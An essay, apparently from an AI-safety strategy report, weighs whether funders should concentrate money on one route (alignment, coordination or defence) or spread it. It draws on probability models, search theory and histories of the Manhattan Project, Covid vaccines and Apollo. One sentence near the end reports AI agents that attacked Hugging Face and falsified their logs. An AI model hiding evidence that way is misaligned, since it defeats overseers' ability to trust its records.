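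Money spent on a route that can definitely work keeps cutting the remaining chance of failure by the same proportion. With a doubtful route, no amount of money can raise the chance of success above the chance that the route is feasible. Spreading money is justified here by doubt about whether the favourite can work at all, since diminishing returns within a route aren't enough to justify it.

Someone who gives A a 90 per cent chance of being feasible, and B 30 per cent, should put all three units into A, even without being certain that A will work. The exception is when the surer route is very slow, in which case it can be worth also funding a quick route that is unlikely to work. Much of the disagreement about portfolios in AI safety may therefore be disagreement about *a*, the chance that A is feasible. A researcher who is confident that enough work will solve alignment has little reason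 to fund anything else, but one who gives it even odds has good reason to fund other routes too.

#### Doubts that the routes share

In the second row of the table, B can work only in worlds where A can too. B then offers no protection against A being impossible, so the funder should give everything to A. The two routes could be linked like this if AI takes off so quickly that no route has time to work. If B instead works only in worlds where A can't, a 2:1 split succeeds 62.2 per cent of the time.

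So the value of a portfolio depends on how much its parts differ. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, an online post, judges plans this way. It criticises Google's April 2025 safety plan for relying on a chain of conditions, because the whole plan fails if any one of them is false. The post lists eight of these conditions. Even if each had a 90 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, all eight would hold only 43 per cent of the time. The post prefers a set of actions in which the second works even if the first one's assumption is false, and the third works even if both earlier assumptions are false.

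That is a sound test, but three plans with separate assumptions need three budgets, and the post doesn't address whether the field can afford them all. It also praises a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher that covers four possible futures but prefers an international halt. According to the post, a halt depends on the fewest conditions and can succeed in several ways. A funder could therefore concentrate on such a route without betting on one assumption.

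#### When the world needs both

In the third row, success requires both routes, so giving everything to the favourite guarantees failure. The best split is equal, however unlikely either route is, because the two values of *a* multiply the result by the same 0.15 under every split. If money works half as fast in one route, that route should get more, about 1.7 of the three units, which is the opposite of the usual advice to fund whatever gives the quickest returns.

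Alignment and coordination may be related in this way. If alignment is very hard, it needs more time than a race allows, and an agreement to slow down only postpones the problem if it never leads to a safe design. If alignment is fairly easy, it could succeed without any agreement. A funder who thinks the two cases equally likely can average the first and third rows. Putting everything in A then succeeds 23.8 per cent of the time, while the 2:1 and equal splits both succeed 31.1 per cent of the time. Funding both routes therefore helps a lot, and getting the proportions exactly right adds almost nothing.

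### Layers of defence

The best-known argument for spreading money across protections against catastrophe comes from *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020), which divides protection into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive and rebuild. A risk causes extinction only if it gets past all three, so the probability of extinction is the product of the chances that it gets past each layer in turn.

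If a risk has a 90 per cent chance of getting past prevention, then a 50 per cent chance of getting past response and a 20 per cent chance of getting past resilience, the chance of extinction is 9 per cent. Halving any one of the three brings it to 4.5 per cent. Cutting ten percentage points from the first brings it to 8 per cent, but cutting ten points from the last brings it to 4.5 per cent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise funders to compare relative changes, and to ask which layer's chance of failure they can halve the most times with a given budget.

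Some layers aren't worth funding. A large asteroid strike would almost certainly cause a global catastrophe, and there may be little anyone can do to prevent that once the asteroid hits, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies. Where every layer has a decent chance of working, returns diminish in each, so a funder who has made the easy improvements in one should move to the next.

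Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say in the paper's abstract that it is usually best to invest significantly in all three layers, but they conclude more cautiously in the body that defence in depth tends to be best "if and only if we can spend relatively much in total". That condition matters a great deal for a small foundation, and it agrees with the 0.85-unit rule above. They also leave out how the layers interact and how to divide money between different risks, and they assume diminishing returns on general grounds rather than estimating them.

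The paper's layers don't match the three routes. Alignment and coordination are both mainly prevention, since each aims to stop a dangerous system from doing harm, while defence is mostly response and resilience. So the paper is a better argument for funding defence alongside the other two than for dividing money between alignment and coordination. Even for defence, the argument is weaker if the danger is a hostile superintelligence, against which extra masks or software patches might be as futile as a response to the asteroid.

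### Thresholds

The objection is strongest in the last row of the table, where a route achieves nothing on less than 2.5 units. Both ways of splitting three units then fail completely, while concentrating them on one route works as well as before.

The answer depends on the size of the budget. With five units, the funder can give each route 2.5 and succeed 60.8 per cent of the time, compared with 49.7 per cent for putting all five into A. Thresholds make concentration the better choice when the budget can clear only one of them. A foundation too small to clear two thresholds alone may be able to do so with partners.

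The choice is harder when nobody knows where the threshold is. Suppose each route's threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and three units, independently of the other's. Concentrating on A still gives 47.5 per cent, because three units are enough to meet any possible threshold. A 2:1 split gives 33.3 per cent and an equal split 28.8. Someone funding a new field is usually unsure both whether a route can work, which is a reason to spread, and how much money it needs, which is a reason to concentrate.

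In *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, Côté and Steuwer (2022) explain why past results are a poor guide in such cases. A farmer needs to clear her field of rocks that take two people to lift. The first worker she tries, working alone, moves nothing. If she judges the next worker by the first one's results, she will never hire anyone, and the rocks will stay. Côté and Steuwer call this reasoning "myopic marginalism" and accuse charity evaluators of it.

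The real examples are social. Footbinding in China lasted a thousand years, then ended within a generation once a large enough minority had given it up. Persuading the first families looked like a waste, because their daughters faced worse marriage prospects and the custom carried on. The benefit came once enough other families had stopped.

They contrast this with a water-treatment plant, which also does nothing until somebody pays its fixed costs, but engineers know what those costs are. The three routes differ in the same way. A funder can find out roughly what a mask factory or a vaccine plant costs and decide whether it is affordable. Nobody can say how many conferences, draft texts and trained inspectors it would take to get Washington and Beijing to sign. For coordination, a poor return so far is therefore weak evidence against further spending. It isn't evidence in favour either,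 since a campaign one unit short of success looks the same as one a hundred units short.

The objection applies only partly to seeding. A funder who splits three units equally between two routes and expects both to deliver is making the mistake it describes. But one who spends less than half a unit seeding both can still put 2.5 units into whichever looks better.

### An early look at a long shot

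The best route is not always the one to work on first, although concentration also assumes that it is. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) shows this with the example of a research department that wants a cheaper way to make a product and will use only one process. The alpha process costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and has equal chances of saving 100 or 55. The omega process costs 20, takes two periods, and has a one-in-five chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing. The interest rate is 10 per cent per period.

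Alpha is cheaper, quicker and less risky, and it saves more on average. If the department could develop only one process, alpha would be worth 55.5 and omega 19.7. Yet the best plan is to develop omega first and fall back on alpha if omega fails, which is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha.

Weitzman's general rule gives each option a reservation price, the guaranteed reward that would leave the searcher indifferent between keeping it and paying to see what the option holds. The searcher should examine options in descending order of reservation price and stop on finding a reward higher than the reservation price of every unexamined option. Omega's reservation price is about 58 and alpha's about 56, so omega comes first. Bad outcomes hardly affect the order, because the only reason to examine an option now rather than later is that it might be good enough to end the search.

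*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of later work, gives a version of the example in which a searcher who opens the safer box first will open the risky one next, whatever the safer one contains. If the searcher starts with the risky box, its contents could change the next step.

The result supports taking an early look at unlikely routes, but this depends partly on some successes being worth more than others. Weitzman also works out the case in which every success brings the same reward *R*. With cost *c*, chance of success *p* and no interest, the reservation price is *R* − *c*/*p*, so the searcher should start with the option that offers the highest chance of success per dollar. If a safe transition is equally valuable whichever route secures it, a long shot deserves no priority for being a long shot, though it may still go first if it is cheap to test. For example,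 a route that costs 10 to test and has a one-in-five chance of success has a *c*/*p* of 50, so it goes before a route that costs 100 and has an even chance, which has a *c*/*p* of 200.

The routes probably don't offer equal rewards, however. A reliable method of aligning superintelligence would remove far more danger than a nationwide patching programme, so a small chance of finding one could justify an early attempt even at some extra cost.

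Weitzman acknowledges that his model leaves out several features, including projects that run in parallel, projects that a sponsor can abandon halfway, and results that reveal something about the other options. He also notes that a binding deadline shifts the best plan towards safer options. In his example, omega followed by alpha takes three periods. If the department had only two periods, alpha alone would be worth 55.5, and starting both at once would be worth 55.9. The good plans differ little in value, so the example is better evidence against dismissing long shots than for putting them first.

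Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, changes another assumption by letting the searcher take an option without examining it. This saves the cost of examination but risks choosing a bad option, and it can change both the best order for examining options and the rule for when to stop. Similarly, a frightened government might sign an agreement without having tested its inspections. An early test would then be useful mainly if leaders could learn of a bad result before they signed.

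### What other funders do

Where a donor should give depends on where the money already is. Suppose other people have put three units into A and nothing into B, and success on either route is enough. One more unit in A raises the chance of success from 47.5 to 49.1 per cent, while the same unit in B raises it to 57.5 per cent. B is the better choice if it has more than about a one-in-twenty chance of being feasible, so a donor can think A is the better route overall and still do more good by funding B.

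*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a forum post from October 2025, applies this to AI. Plan 1 is an international agreement to stop the race to superintelligence, and Plan 2 is to make the transition go well even if the race continues. The post argues that Plan 2 receives so much more money that an extra dollar does more good in Plan 1, even for people who place more hope in Plan 2. One commenter goes further and says that allocation should depend more on how neglected a plan is than on how likely it is, and that every major possibility deserves some preparation.

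The reasoning is valid, but the post gives no figures for the funding gap, and its author describes himself as an alignment pessimist. A route may also be neglected because it is below its threshold or can't use the money. Another commenter points out that the plans can conflict, since people who don't expect to stop the race and are hopeful about alignment may want to move faster. If work on one route makes another harder, the gain from adding the second is smaller than in the table.

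Donors who take turns can reach a good division without anyone planning it. Suppose three donors have one unit each and can see what earlier donors did. The first chooses A, the second B and the third A, which gives the 2:1 split and 54.0 per cent. Giving What We Can's *Should you only donate to one charity* describes the same process, in which people give to the best charity until it has no room for more funding, and then the next people give to the second-best. But if all three donors choose at once, they all pick A and get 47.5 per cent. *Philanthropic diversification* gives this as a reason for donors to coordinate.

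In *Ozy vs. Scott on Charity Baskets* (2014), the bloggers Ozy and Scott Alexander argue about whether a community needs variety in its own right. Ozy says that most people should give to a single charity, but that the best one differs from person to person, so the community ends up with a spread. Scott replies that this confuses aversion to disaster with diminishing returns, and that once the two are separated, diversifying isn't necessary in quite the way Ozy thinks. For a field trying to prevent a single catastrophe, the calculations above favour a spread even without any special aversion to disaster, provided someone notices when the favourite route can no longer make good use of more money.

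Thresholds complicate taking turns, because the first donor to an empty route achieves nothing alone. The one charity theorem offers a partial answer. If a donor doesn't know how much others will give, the chance of success can rise smoothly with the size of their gift, even if the project has a sharp threshold. A small pledge to a project on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter is an example. Suppose a route needs 2.5 units and others will give it some amount between zero and three, all equally likely. A gift of one unit raises the chance of reaching the threshold from one-sixth to one-half, and a gift of a tenth of a unit raises it by a tenth as much. This works only if others might give. For a route that nobody else is considering, the donor has to find partners first.

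Other funders may also react. With three units in A and one that a large foundation has promised to B, the total is 57.5 per cent. A small donor who adds a unit to B should raise this by 3.7 points. But if the foundation responds by moving its own unit to A, the total rises by only 1.3 points, and the small donor has in effect funded A. A foundation that wants others to help keep a neglected route open has to promise not to withdraw its own money when they contribute.

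### People, political attention and leaders' time

The calculations treat the budget as money, which a funder can move freely. Other resources are harder to move, and some may be scarcer.

Talent is the most obvious resource the routes compete for. In *The Bread and Butter Problem in AI Policy*, Brundage compares safety and security work to too little butter on too much bread, because only a tiny fraction of the AI industry's talent, and very little time, goes into making each system safe and secure. He is describing how people are spread across companies and products, not across the three routes, but the same people often serve several routes. Funding every route at once may therefore mostly bid up the salaries of people already in the field.

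The best division between routes also depends on people's skills. Money moved from defence to alignment is as useful as any other money, but a specialist in airport disease surveillance who moves to alignment may be of little use for years. It is therefore better to spread people across routes according to their skills, even when a funder would rather concentrate the money on one. The exception is the few people who can direct a programme. If one experienced director divides a week between three routes, each may get less than the minimum attention it needs to make progress, just as a route can get too little money.

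Whether a gift is small also depends on the route. A grant that pays for ten people makes little difference to the alignment work of the large AI companies, but it would enlarge a verification field of 50 people by a fifth. The one charity theorem assumes gifts too small to change the returns, so it fits the first case much better than the second. A medium-sized foundation can run into diminishing returns in verification while being too small to affect alignment much.

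The case for concentration is stronger for political attention than for money. *The one charity theorem* extends its argument from money to influence, concluding that someone with a little influence over a system as large as a government should probably use all of it on one problem. A legislator who hears three requests from the same group may act on none of them, and a campaign that falls just short of a majority gets no law. Still, Leicht warns in *The Flood* that concentrated bets can misfire. He wants to hear from politicians who care about safety but disagree with its usual advocates on other questions, and he worries that recent campaigns will make them afraid to speak up.

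Funding several organisations spreads risk only if outsiders can tell them apart. Leicht's *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* argues that AI safety policy groups work on very similar things and look like a single cluster, so when one does something unpopular, all of them suffer. Their chances of failure are therefore linked, as they are for groups lobbying for the same bill, and funding several of them provides less protection than it seems to. Null, an economist who studies charitable giving, describes a related waste. With so many donors and charities acting separately, a donor is more likely to support several charities that serve the same purpose but aren't equally productive.

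Leaders' time is the hardest of these resources to increase, because funders can't buy more of it. The routes need very different amounts of it. Alignment research can go on for years without a head of government's attention, and most defensive measures need only officials and a budget. An agreement between rivals needs leaders at the start, during every deadlock and at the signing. American and Chinese negotiators who spend a year on an incident channel also have less time to negotiate inspections. A government could therefore reasonably put most of its money into alignment and defence, and nearly all the time its leaders can spare for AI safety into coordination.

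## What happened when past programmes pursued several approaches at once?

Most of the numbers in the calculations about whether to spread or concentrate money are invented. The US government has faced this choice with real budgets and deadlines while developing the atomic bomb, Covid-19 vaccines and a Moon lander. Coronavirus research before the pandemic is a smaller case, in which one early investment lapsed and another proved useful.

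### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, needed either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. Plutonium barely exists in nature, so engineers had to make it in nuclear reactors.

By May 1942 scientists were working on three ways of separating uranium as well as on piles (early nuclear reactors). Gaseous diffusion pushes uranium gas through a fine barrier, the electromagnetic method sorts atoms with giant magnets, and centrifuges spin the gas. According to a US Department of Energy history (2010), the project's advisers couldn't identify a front-runner, so they recommended pushing all four methods towards full production. James Conant, one of the project's leaders, had argued that the methods looked equally promising but that one might take six months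 or a year longer than another. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) quotes his warning that anyone who dropped some of them "may be betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

That autumn the advisers considered relying only on the electromagnetic method, which was then ahead, but Conant dissuaded them. In December 1942 President Roosevelt approved full-scale plants under a plan that itemised $500 million. The costs below come from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* and run to the end of 1945, when the total had reached $1.89 billion.

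| Method | What managers did | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic separation | Full plant approved 1942, doubled in 1943 | $478 million | Final stage of enrichment |
| Gaseous diffusion | Full plant approved 1942, reduced in 1943 to supplying the electromagnetic plant | $512 million | Middle stage |
| Thermal diffusion | Passed over in 1942, added in 1944 | $16 million | First stage |
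| Centrifuge | No full plant, research ended in January 1944 | Not listed separately | None during the war |
| Plutonium piles at Hanford | Full plant approved 1942 | $390 million | Plutonium for two of the three bombs exploded in 1945 |

The managers skipped the pilot-plant stage for the big uranium plants to save time, which led to problems and delays. The first electromagnetic unit broke down in December 1943 because rust and sediment had shorted its magnet coils, and the first four units didn't run together until April 1944, four months late. The gaseous diffusion plant was under construction in Tennessee before anyone could make a good enough barrier for it.

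In 1942 the leaders of the Manhattan Project judged thermal diffusion, which separates uranium isotopes in tall heated columns, to be too slow, but the Navy kept a small programme going. In the spring of 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb-design laboratory at Los Alamos, suggested using the method. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, gave a contractor 90 days to build a plant about 21 times the size of the Navy's. Engineers then ran it in series with the project's two other uranium plants. According to the National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium*, thermal diffusion raised the share of uranium-235 to 0.9 per cent, gaseous diffusion to as much as 23 per cent and the electromagnetic plant to as much as 90 per cent. The Department of Energy concludes that it took the output of all three plants to make the war's only uranium bomb.

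Lenfle uses this episode to criticise the usual theory of parallel development, including Nelson's, in which managers run several approaches and keep the best. The bomb's managers did better by combining approaches that had each fallen short, and by adding one late. Combining approaches also suits the AI safety routes better than choosing one, since coordination can give alignment research more time, much as slightly enriched uranium made the next plant more productive. The late addition cost less than 1 per cent of the project's budget, but it was possible only because another funder had kept supporting a discarded approach.

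#### The centrifuge

Many scientists at first thought the centrifuge was the most promising method. By late 1942 the experimental machine had achieved only 60 per cent of the separation that theory predicted, according to the Department of Energy's *Centrifuges*. A plant planned for 6,000 machines might therefore need 25,000, and the full-size model kept breaking down. Groves's committee decided that November not to build a plant but allowed limited research to continue for another 14 months.

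Whether abandoning the centrifuge was a mistake is still in dispute. The Nuclear Museum describes a machine that could run only briefly before it failed. Reed's *Centrifugation and the Manhattan Project* reports, from Army documents, that by early 1944 engineers had tested a full-scale prototype at close to production speed, and that pilot units had come near the predicted enrichment. Even if Reed is right, dropping the centrifuge was probably the right decision for the war. Construction of a full gaseous diffusion plant began in 1943, and the plant contributed only in 1945, so a centrifuge plant begun in 1944 would almost certainly have been too late. Centrifuges later became the world's standard way of enriching uranium, so the best approach in the long run can still be the right one to cut before a deadline.

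#### The backup design

The Los Alamos laboratory also worked on more than one bomb design. The favoured one was a gun that fired one piece of material into another. A small group worked on a backup called implosion, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium from all sides. A still smaller group studied a hydrogen bomb, which nobody expected to finish during the war.

In April 1944 the first plutonium made in a reactor reached Los Alamos. Its atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples, which meant that a gun-type plutonium bomb would go off too early and fizzle. By July the physicists were sure of this. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion in two weeks, the engineers settled the design around the end of February 1945, and the army tested it on 16 July. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki on 9 August used the same design.

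The implosion backup is the clearest success for seeding in any of the cases. Los Alamos cost $74 million, about 4 per cent of the project's total, and the implosion group was a small part of it at first. If nobody had been working on implosion, the $390 million plutonium complex would have had no bomb to supply. In 1942 the chemical company DuPont had thought plutonium was unlikely to be mass-produced by 1945. Plutonium ended up supplying two bombs for much less than the three uranium plants, which cost just over $1 billion and supplied one.

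Other backups turned out not to be needed. The Manhattan Project spent about $27 million on plants to make heavy water, partly in case graphite failed as the material that slows neutrons in a reactor, but the Hanford reactors used graphite successfully.

The United States spent this much because it feared that Germany would build a bomb first, but Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test. Even with almost unlimited money and several methods pursued at once, the project took two and a half years from Roosevelt's approval, which came four years after physicists discovered fission.

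### The Covid-19 vaccines

Operation Warp Speed, which the US government launched in May 2020, aimed to have the first COVID-19 vaccine doses ready by January 2021. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit by Congress's spending watchdog, reports that the programme deliberately chose candidates that provoke immunity in different ways. According to HSToday, a trade publication, the programme committed more than $10 billion to six candidates.

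| Candidate | Type | US authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer–BioNTech | Messenger RNA | December 2020 |
| Moderna | Messenger RNA | December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Modified harmless virus | February 2021 |
| Novavax | Protein | July 2022 |
| AstraZeneca | Modified harmless virus | Never, though Britain authorised it in December 2020 |
| Sanofi–GSK | Protein | Never |

Choosing different types of vaccine reduces the risk that every candidate fails, because vaccines of one type may fail together. Suppose each of six candidates has a 30 per cent chance of success. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that all six fail is 12 per cent. If they come in three pairs that each succeed or fail together, it is 34 per cent. If all six use one technique and succeed or fail together, it is 70 per cent.

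Experience was a poor guide to which Covid-19 vaccines would succeed. Both vaccines authorised in 2020 used messenger RNA, a technique that had never produced a licensed vaccine. Sanofi and Merck were among the world's largest vaccine makers, but Sanofi fell behind in December 2020 after its candidate provoked a weak response in older adults, and Merck abandoned its two candidates in January 2021. A cautious funder with money for only one vaccine might well have picked Sanofi or Merck.

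Warp Speed deserves only part of the credit, however. It paid for much of Moderna's development, but Pfizer, which succeeded first, took no American money for development. Pfizer's success was partly the result of a $1.95 billion advance order, payable only if the vaccine worked. Such an order costs a government nothing if the product fails, so it is an attractive way to fund verification devices or protective equipment, provided that the company is rich enough to carry the risk until it has a working product.

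#### Paying for factories early

Warp Speed paid several manufacturers to build factories during the trials, accepting that some would prove useless. It paid much of *K* before learning whether each route was viable, because expanding after the trials would have been too slow.

Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) argue in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* that more production capacity was worth far more than it cost because it meant earlier vaccination. The pandemic was killing hundreds of thousands of people and reducing world output by hundreds of billions of dollars every month. A co-author's post on the blog Marginal Revolution, *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* (2021), values the world's 2021 capacity of about three billion courses at $17.4 trillion. The third billion accounts for $2.4 trillion of that, though another estimate puts it at $1.75 trillion.

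On the higher figure, the first two billion courses were worth about $7,500 each and the third billion $2,400 each. Even the third billion were worth far more than the $4 to $60 a course that governments were paying. Manufacturers would have earned only about $30 billion from them, so they had little reason to build the extra factories on their own. The post estimates that governments had spent roughly $20 billion on vaccines. Spending that much again would have broken even if it had a 1 per cent chance of adding the third billion courses.

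These economists had urged governments to spend more, so they were in effect evaluating their own advice, and valuing lives and lost schooling in dollars takes many assumptions. But their conclusion would hold even with a tenfold error. The harder problem is that spending doesn't reliably produce capacity, as the contaminated doses in the Baltimore plant showed. The vaccine supply chains also had to be built from scratch in 2020 and 2021, as Bown (2022) describes.

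### Two investments in coronavirus research

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a disease caused by a relative of the Covid-19 virus, appeared in late 2002, killed nearly 800 people and had disappeared by 2004. Researchers in Texas spent years on a vaccine, but funding stopped in 2016 and they put it in a freezer, according to *Potential coronavirus vaccine may be tucked away in Houston freezer, researchers say* (Campion, 2020). The Independent reported that Peter Hotez, who helped lead the work, told Congress in March 2020 that by the time the vaccine was ready for human trials, nobody was interested in a coronavirus vaccine. Work on it had resumed by that month.

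Hotez thought the vaccine might also protect people against the new virus. This was only a possibility, because the spike proteins the two viruses use to enter cells differ in about a quarter of their amino acids. A small human trial in 2016 would more likely have helped by giving regulators safety data and the team experience of running a trial. The investment wasn't a complete waste, because the group used similar methods to design Corbevax, a cheap protein vaccine that India authorised in December 2021, a year after the first Western vaccines.

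The second line of research concerned the spike protein itself. The protein changes shape as it enters a cell, and the immune system responds best to its original shape. By 2017 scientists at the US National Institutes of Health and several universities had found that changing two of the protein's amino acids holds it in that shape. They made the discovery in other coronaviruses, including the one that causes Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), which had emerged in 2012. Within days of seeing the new virus's genome, the institutes and Moderna settled on a vaccine design that used the two changes, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March 2020. Pfizer, Johnson & Johnson and Novavax used the same changes in their vaccines.

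One difference is that the Texas team had a vaccine for one virus, and demand for it ended when the virus vanished, whereas the spike work produced a method that applied to a whole family of viruses. The spike researchers also mostly worked in permanent institutions that studied other viruses in the meantime, so maintaining their skills didn't depend on interest in SARS. Their next step was cheap laboratory work, while the Texas vaccine needed an expensive trial before it could become more valuable.

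Two cases are too few to show which difference mattered most, and it was partly luck that MERS kept coronavirus research going. Still, the comparison favours early funding for methods that would be useful under many outcomes. In verification, that would mean funding tamper-proof casings that fit any AI chip before funding a monitoring device for one maker's products.

Nobody knew in 2016 which virus would come next, so the case for paying for the SARS trial should also count the cost of similar trials for other viruses. If the SARS trial would have cost $30 million, and vaccinating the world a month sooner is worth $300 billion, the trial would have paid for itself with a one-in-10,000 chance of saving that month. A similar trial for each of the roughly 25 families of viruses that infect people would have cost $750 million, and would have needed a one-in-400 chance. That still looks like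 a bargain, though the warning from Sarma and colleagues about large catastrophes applies here too.

### The Moon landing

Apollo, the programme to put Americans on the Moon by the end of the 1960s, is the best argument for concentrating on one approach. NASA seriously considered three ways to get there. In direct ascent, one enormous rocket would fly to the Moon and land. In Earth-orbit rendezvous, crews would assemble the ship near Earth from parts launched separately. In lunar-orbit rendezvous, the main ship would circle the Moon while a small lander went down to the surface and back.

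Lunar-orbit rendezvous was at first an unlikely choice, and the group planning the spacecraft was sceptical of it. *Enchanted Rendezvous*, a NASA monograph, reprints the letters that an engineer, John Houbolt, wrote in May and November 1961, arguing for it to the agency's leadership. By early 1962 managers had largely ruled out direct ascent, because nobody could build the rocket within the decade. According to NASA, the Earth-orbit method would have failed if one of its rockets didn't reach orbit, and it would have had to land a very large vehicle on the Moon.

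Joseph Shea, a NASA deputy director, then led a comparison of the three methods' cost and schedule. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the spacecraft, his staff estimated that the lunar-orbit method would cost $9.2 billion, against $10.6 billion for either of the others, and would allow a landing six to eight months sooner. They found no serious technical obstacle to any of the three.

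Apollo eventually cost about $25 billion, on a broader count, so a 13 per cent difference between two early estimates was weak evidence. It mattered more that NASA made a decision. In the U.S. House of Representatives' hearing record, *NASA Lunar Orbit Rendezvous Decision*, a programme manager explains that he couldn't schedule the rocket against the spacecraft, or balance their funds, until the agency had chosen a method. Wernher von Braun, who ran the rocket centre and was a leading advocate of Earth-orbit rendezvous, gave up his preference at a meeting on 7 June 1962, largely so that final design could begin. NASA announced its choice that July and landed on the Moon seven years later.

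Concentrating on one method worked here for reasons that don't apply everywhere. The three methods needed different vehicles, so carrying two of them to the end would have meant building much of the programme twice. Engineers could also compare them on paper, because they understood the physics. Even so, NASA tested early the riskiest assumption, that two spacecraft could meet and dock in orbit. This had never been done, and the smaller Gemini missions achieved both steps by March 1966, more than three years before the landing.

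The Soviet Union, by contrast, divided its lunar work among rival design bureaus and didn't approve a landing until 1964. Its N1 Moon rocket failed on all four launches. The late start and smaller budget would probably have been enough to lose the race, but the divided effort is still a plausible example of spreading money too thinly for any approach to succeed.

NASA considered several approaches while doing so cost only salaries, and committed to one before it ordered the main hardware. The Manhattan Project's managers took several approaches into construction because they couldn't rank them by calculation. A funder of AI safety is closer to the Manhattan Project's position, since calculation alone can't settle whether alignment will work or whether a rival state will accept inspectors.

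### How closely AI safety resembles these cases

People remember these programmes because they succeeded, but parallel approaches often fail. In 1984 the US health secretary hoped to have a vaccine against AIDS ready for testing in about two years. Researchers have since tested several types of vaccine in large trials, but nobody has licensed one. The most effective cut infections by about 31 per cent in a trial in Thailand, reported in 2009. The effort had a known goal, a clear test of success and decades of funding, but the virus mutates so quickly that every approach has run into the same obstacle. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* looked at more ordinary projects, which helps correct for the focus on famous ones, but even those managers were usually trying to meet a stated requirement.

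The successful programmes also had enough money to avoid the hardest choices. Brookings estimates that the bomb cost $20 billion in 1996 dollars up to August 1945, or 0.6 per cent of the total American war cost of about $3.3 trillion. When copper ran short, Groves borrowed nearly 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind his magnets. Secrecy freed him from most peacetime politics. No safety foundation has that kind of backing, and a government would probably provide it only after a disaster, which may be too late for the slower routes.

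Officials and engineers can also test most defensive measures and verification devices, much as regulators tested the vaccines, but they cannot test a treaty this way. Adding parallel negotiating teams does not make a rival government want to sign one.

Alignment is the hardest route to compare with past programmes, and the plutonium gun may be the closest parallel. The gun looked usable when physicists tested early plutonium samples from a laboratory accelerator. Only plutonium from a working reactor showed that it would not work, but the bomb was not due for more than a year and a backup team was already in place. Alignment methods that work on today's models could likewise fail on later ones, and developers may have much less time to respond. They also face a difficulty the physicists did not, because AI systems can hide evidence. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example,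 falsified their logs.

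## How do AI timelines and AI researchers change the case for starting early?

Funders of AI safety don't know how long they have, and they may soon be able to hand much of the work to AI systems. If the deadline is near, slow routes won't mature in time. Cheap AI researchers could reduce the disadvantage of starting some routes late, but they may also bring the deadline closer.

### Five effects of timing

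In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord described five ways the value of safety work depends on when people do it.

Only one of these considerations, nearsightedness, favours waiting. The further away a danger is, the less anyone knows about its form, so early work may address the wrong risk or a problem that mainstream researchers would have solved anyway. This is the same argument as the option value of waiting.

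The other four favour an early start. Course setting means finding out that a field is heading the wrong way, and the sooner this happens, the more effort it saves. Self-improvement covers lasting gains in ability, such as a degree or a better-run organisation. Growth means using labour now to get more labour later, for example by recruiting. Serial depth is the number of steps people must complete one after another, as builders finish each storey of a skyscraper before starting the next.

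Ord thought these effects could be large. Research on a specific danger might be worth less than a tenth as much now as later, while work on growing the field or setting its direction might be worth ten times as much now. He therefore recommended spending a decade building general capacity and doing most of the specific research afterward.

The argument from long lead times rests on serial depth, the effect Ord was least sure of. The business examples he knew suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most. Treaties and chip replacement take much longer, so his doubt seems too strong for coordination and parts of defence.

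His advice also depended on when human-level AI was expected. In a survey of 174 experts, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, then about 25 years away. Someone who now expects AGI in the early 2030s can accept all five effects and still conclude that it is time for specific research.

The Global Priorities Project also published the essay. Twelve years later, a forum featured it and asked readers whether the field had divided its effort well since. One commenter thought the field still lacked the talent and power that big problems demand, and had repeatedly drained people from the programmes that made it grow. This is one person's impression, but it is consistent with there being about 50 people working on verification.

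### Work aimed at early or late arrival

A funder who starts a slow route is betting that AI will arrive late enough for the route to finish. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compares such bets by separating scenarios where human-level AI comes within 20 years from those where it comes 20 to 70 years from now.

He assumed that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, even to within a factor of ten. In that case the chance of success rises roughly with the logarithm of the total effort, so each extra unit is worth less in proportion to the effort that others will make. Early worlds leave less time for others to help. The value of work aimed at early worlds, relative to work aimed at late ones, is then the product of three ratios:

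- how likely early arrival is compared with late arrival (median estimate 0.22)
- how well today's researchers can foresee what will be useful in each case (1.5)
- how much more total effort the late problem will receive (10)

That gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so work aimed at early worlds is about three times as valuable, although those worlds are less likely.

The calculation assumes that work today doesn't affect how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that effort on each problem grows exponentially, so a 1 per cent boost today lasts. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received, and he estimated that the late problem had received three times as much as the early one. This changes the ratio to 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work aimed at late worlds about 1.5 times as valuable as work aimed at early ones.

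These medians come from a handful of colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their estimates of the gap in effort had a median of ten but ranged from 1.4 to 30, and using 1.4 lowers the first result from 3.3 to about 0.5. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that neither kind of work is much better than the other, and that the field was perhaps neglecting the possibility that AI arrives early.

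### What the 2026 forecasts do to a late start

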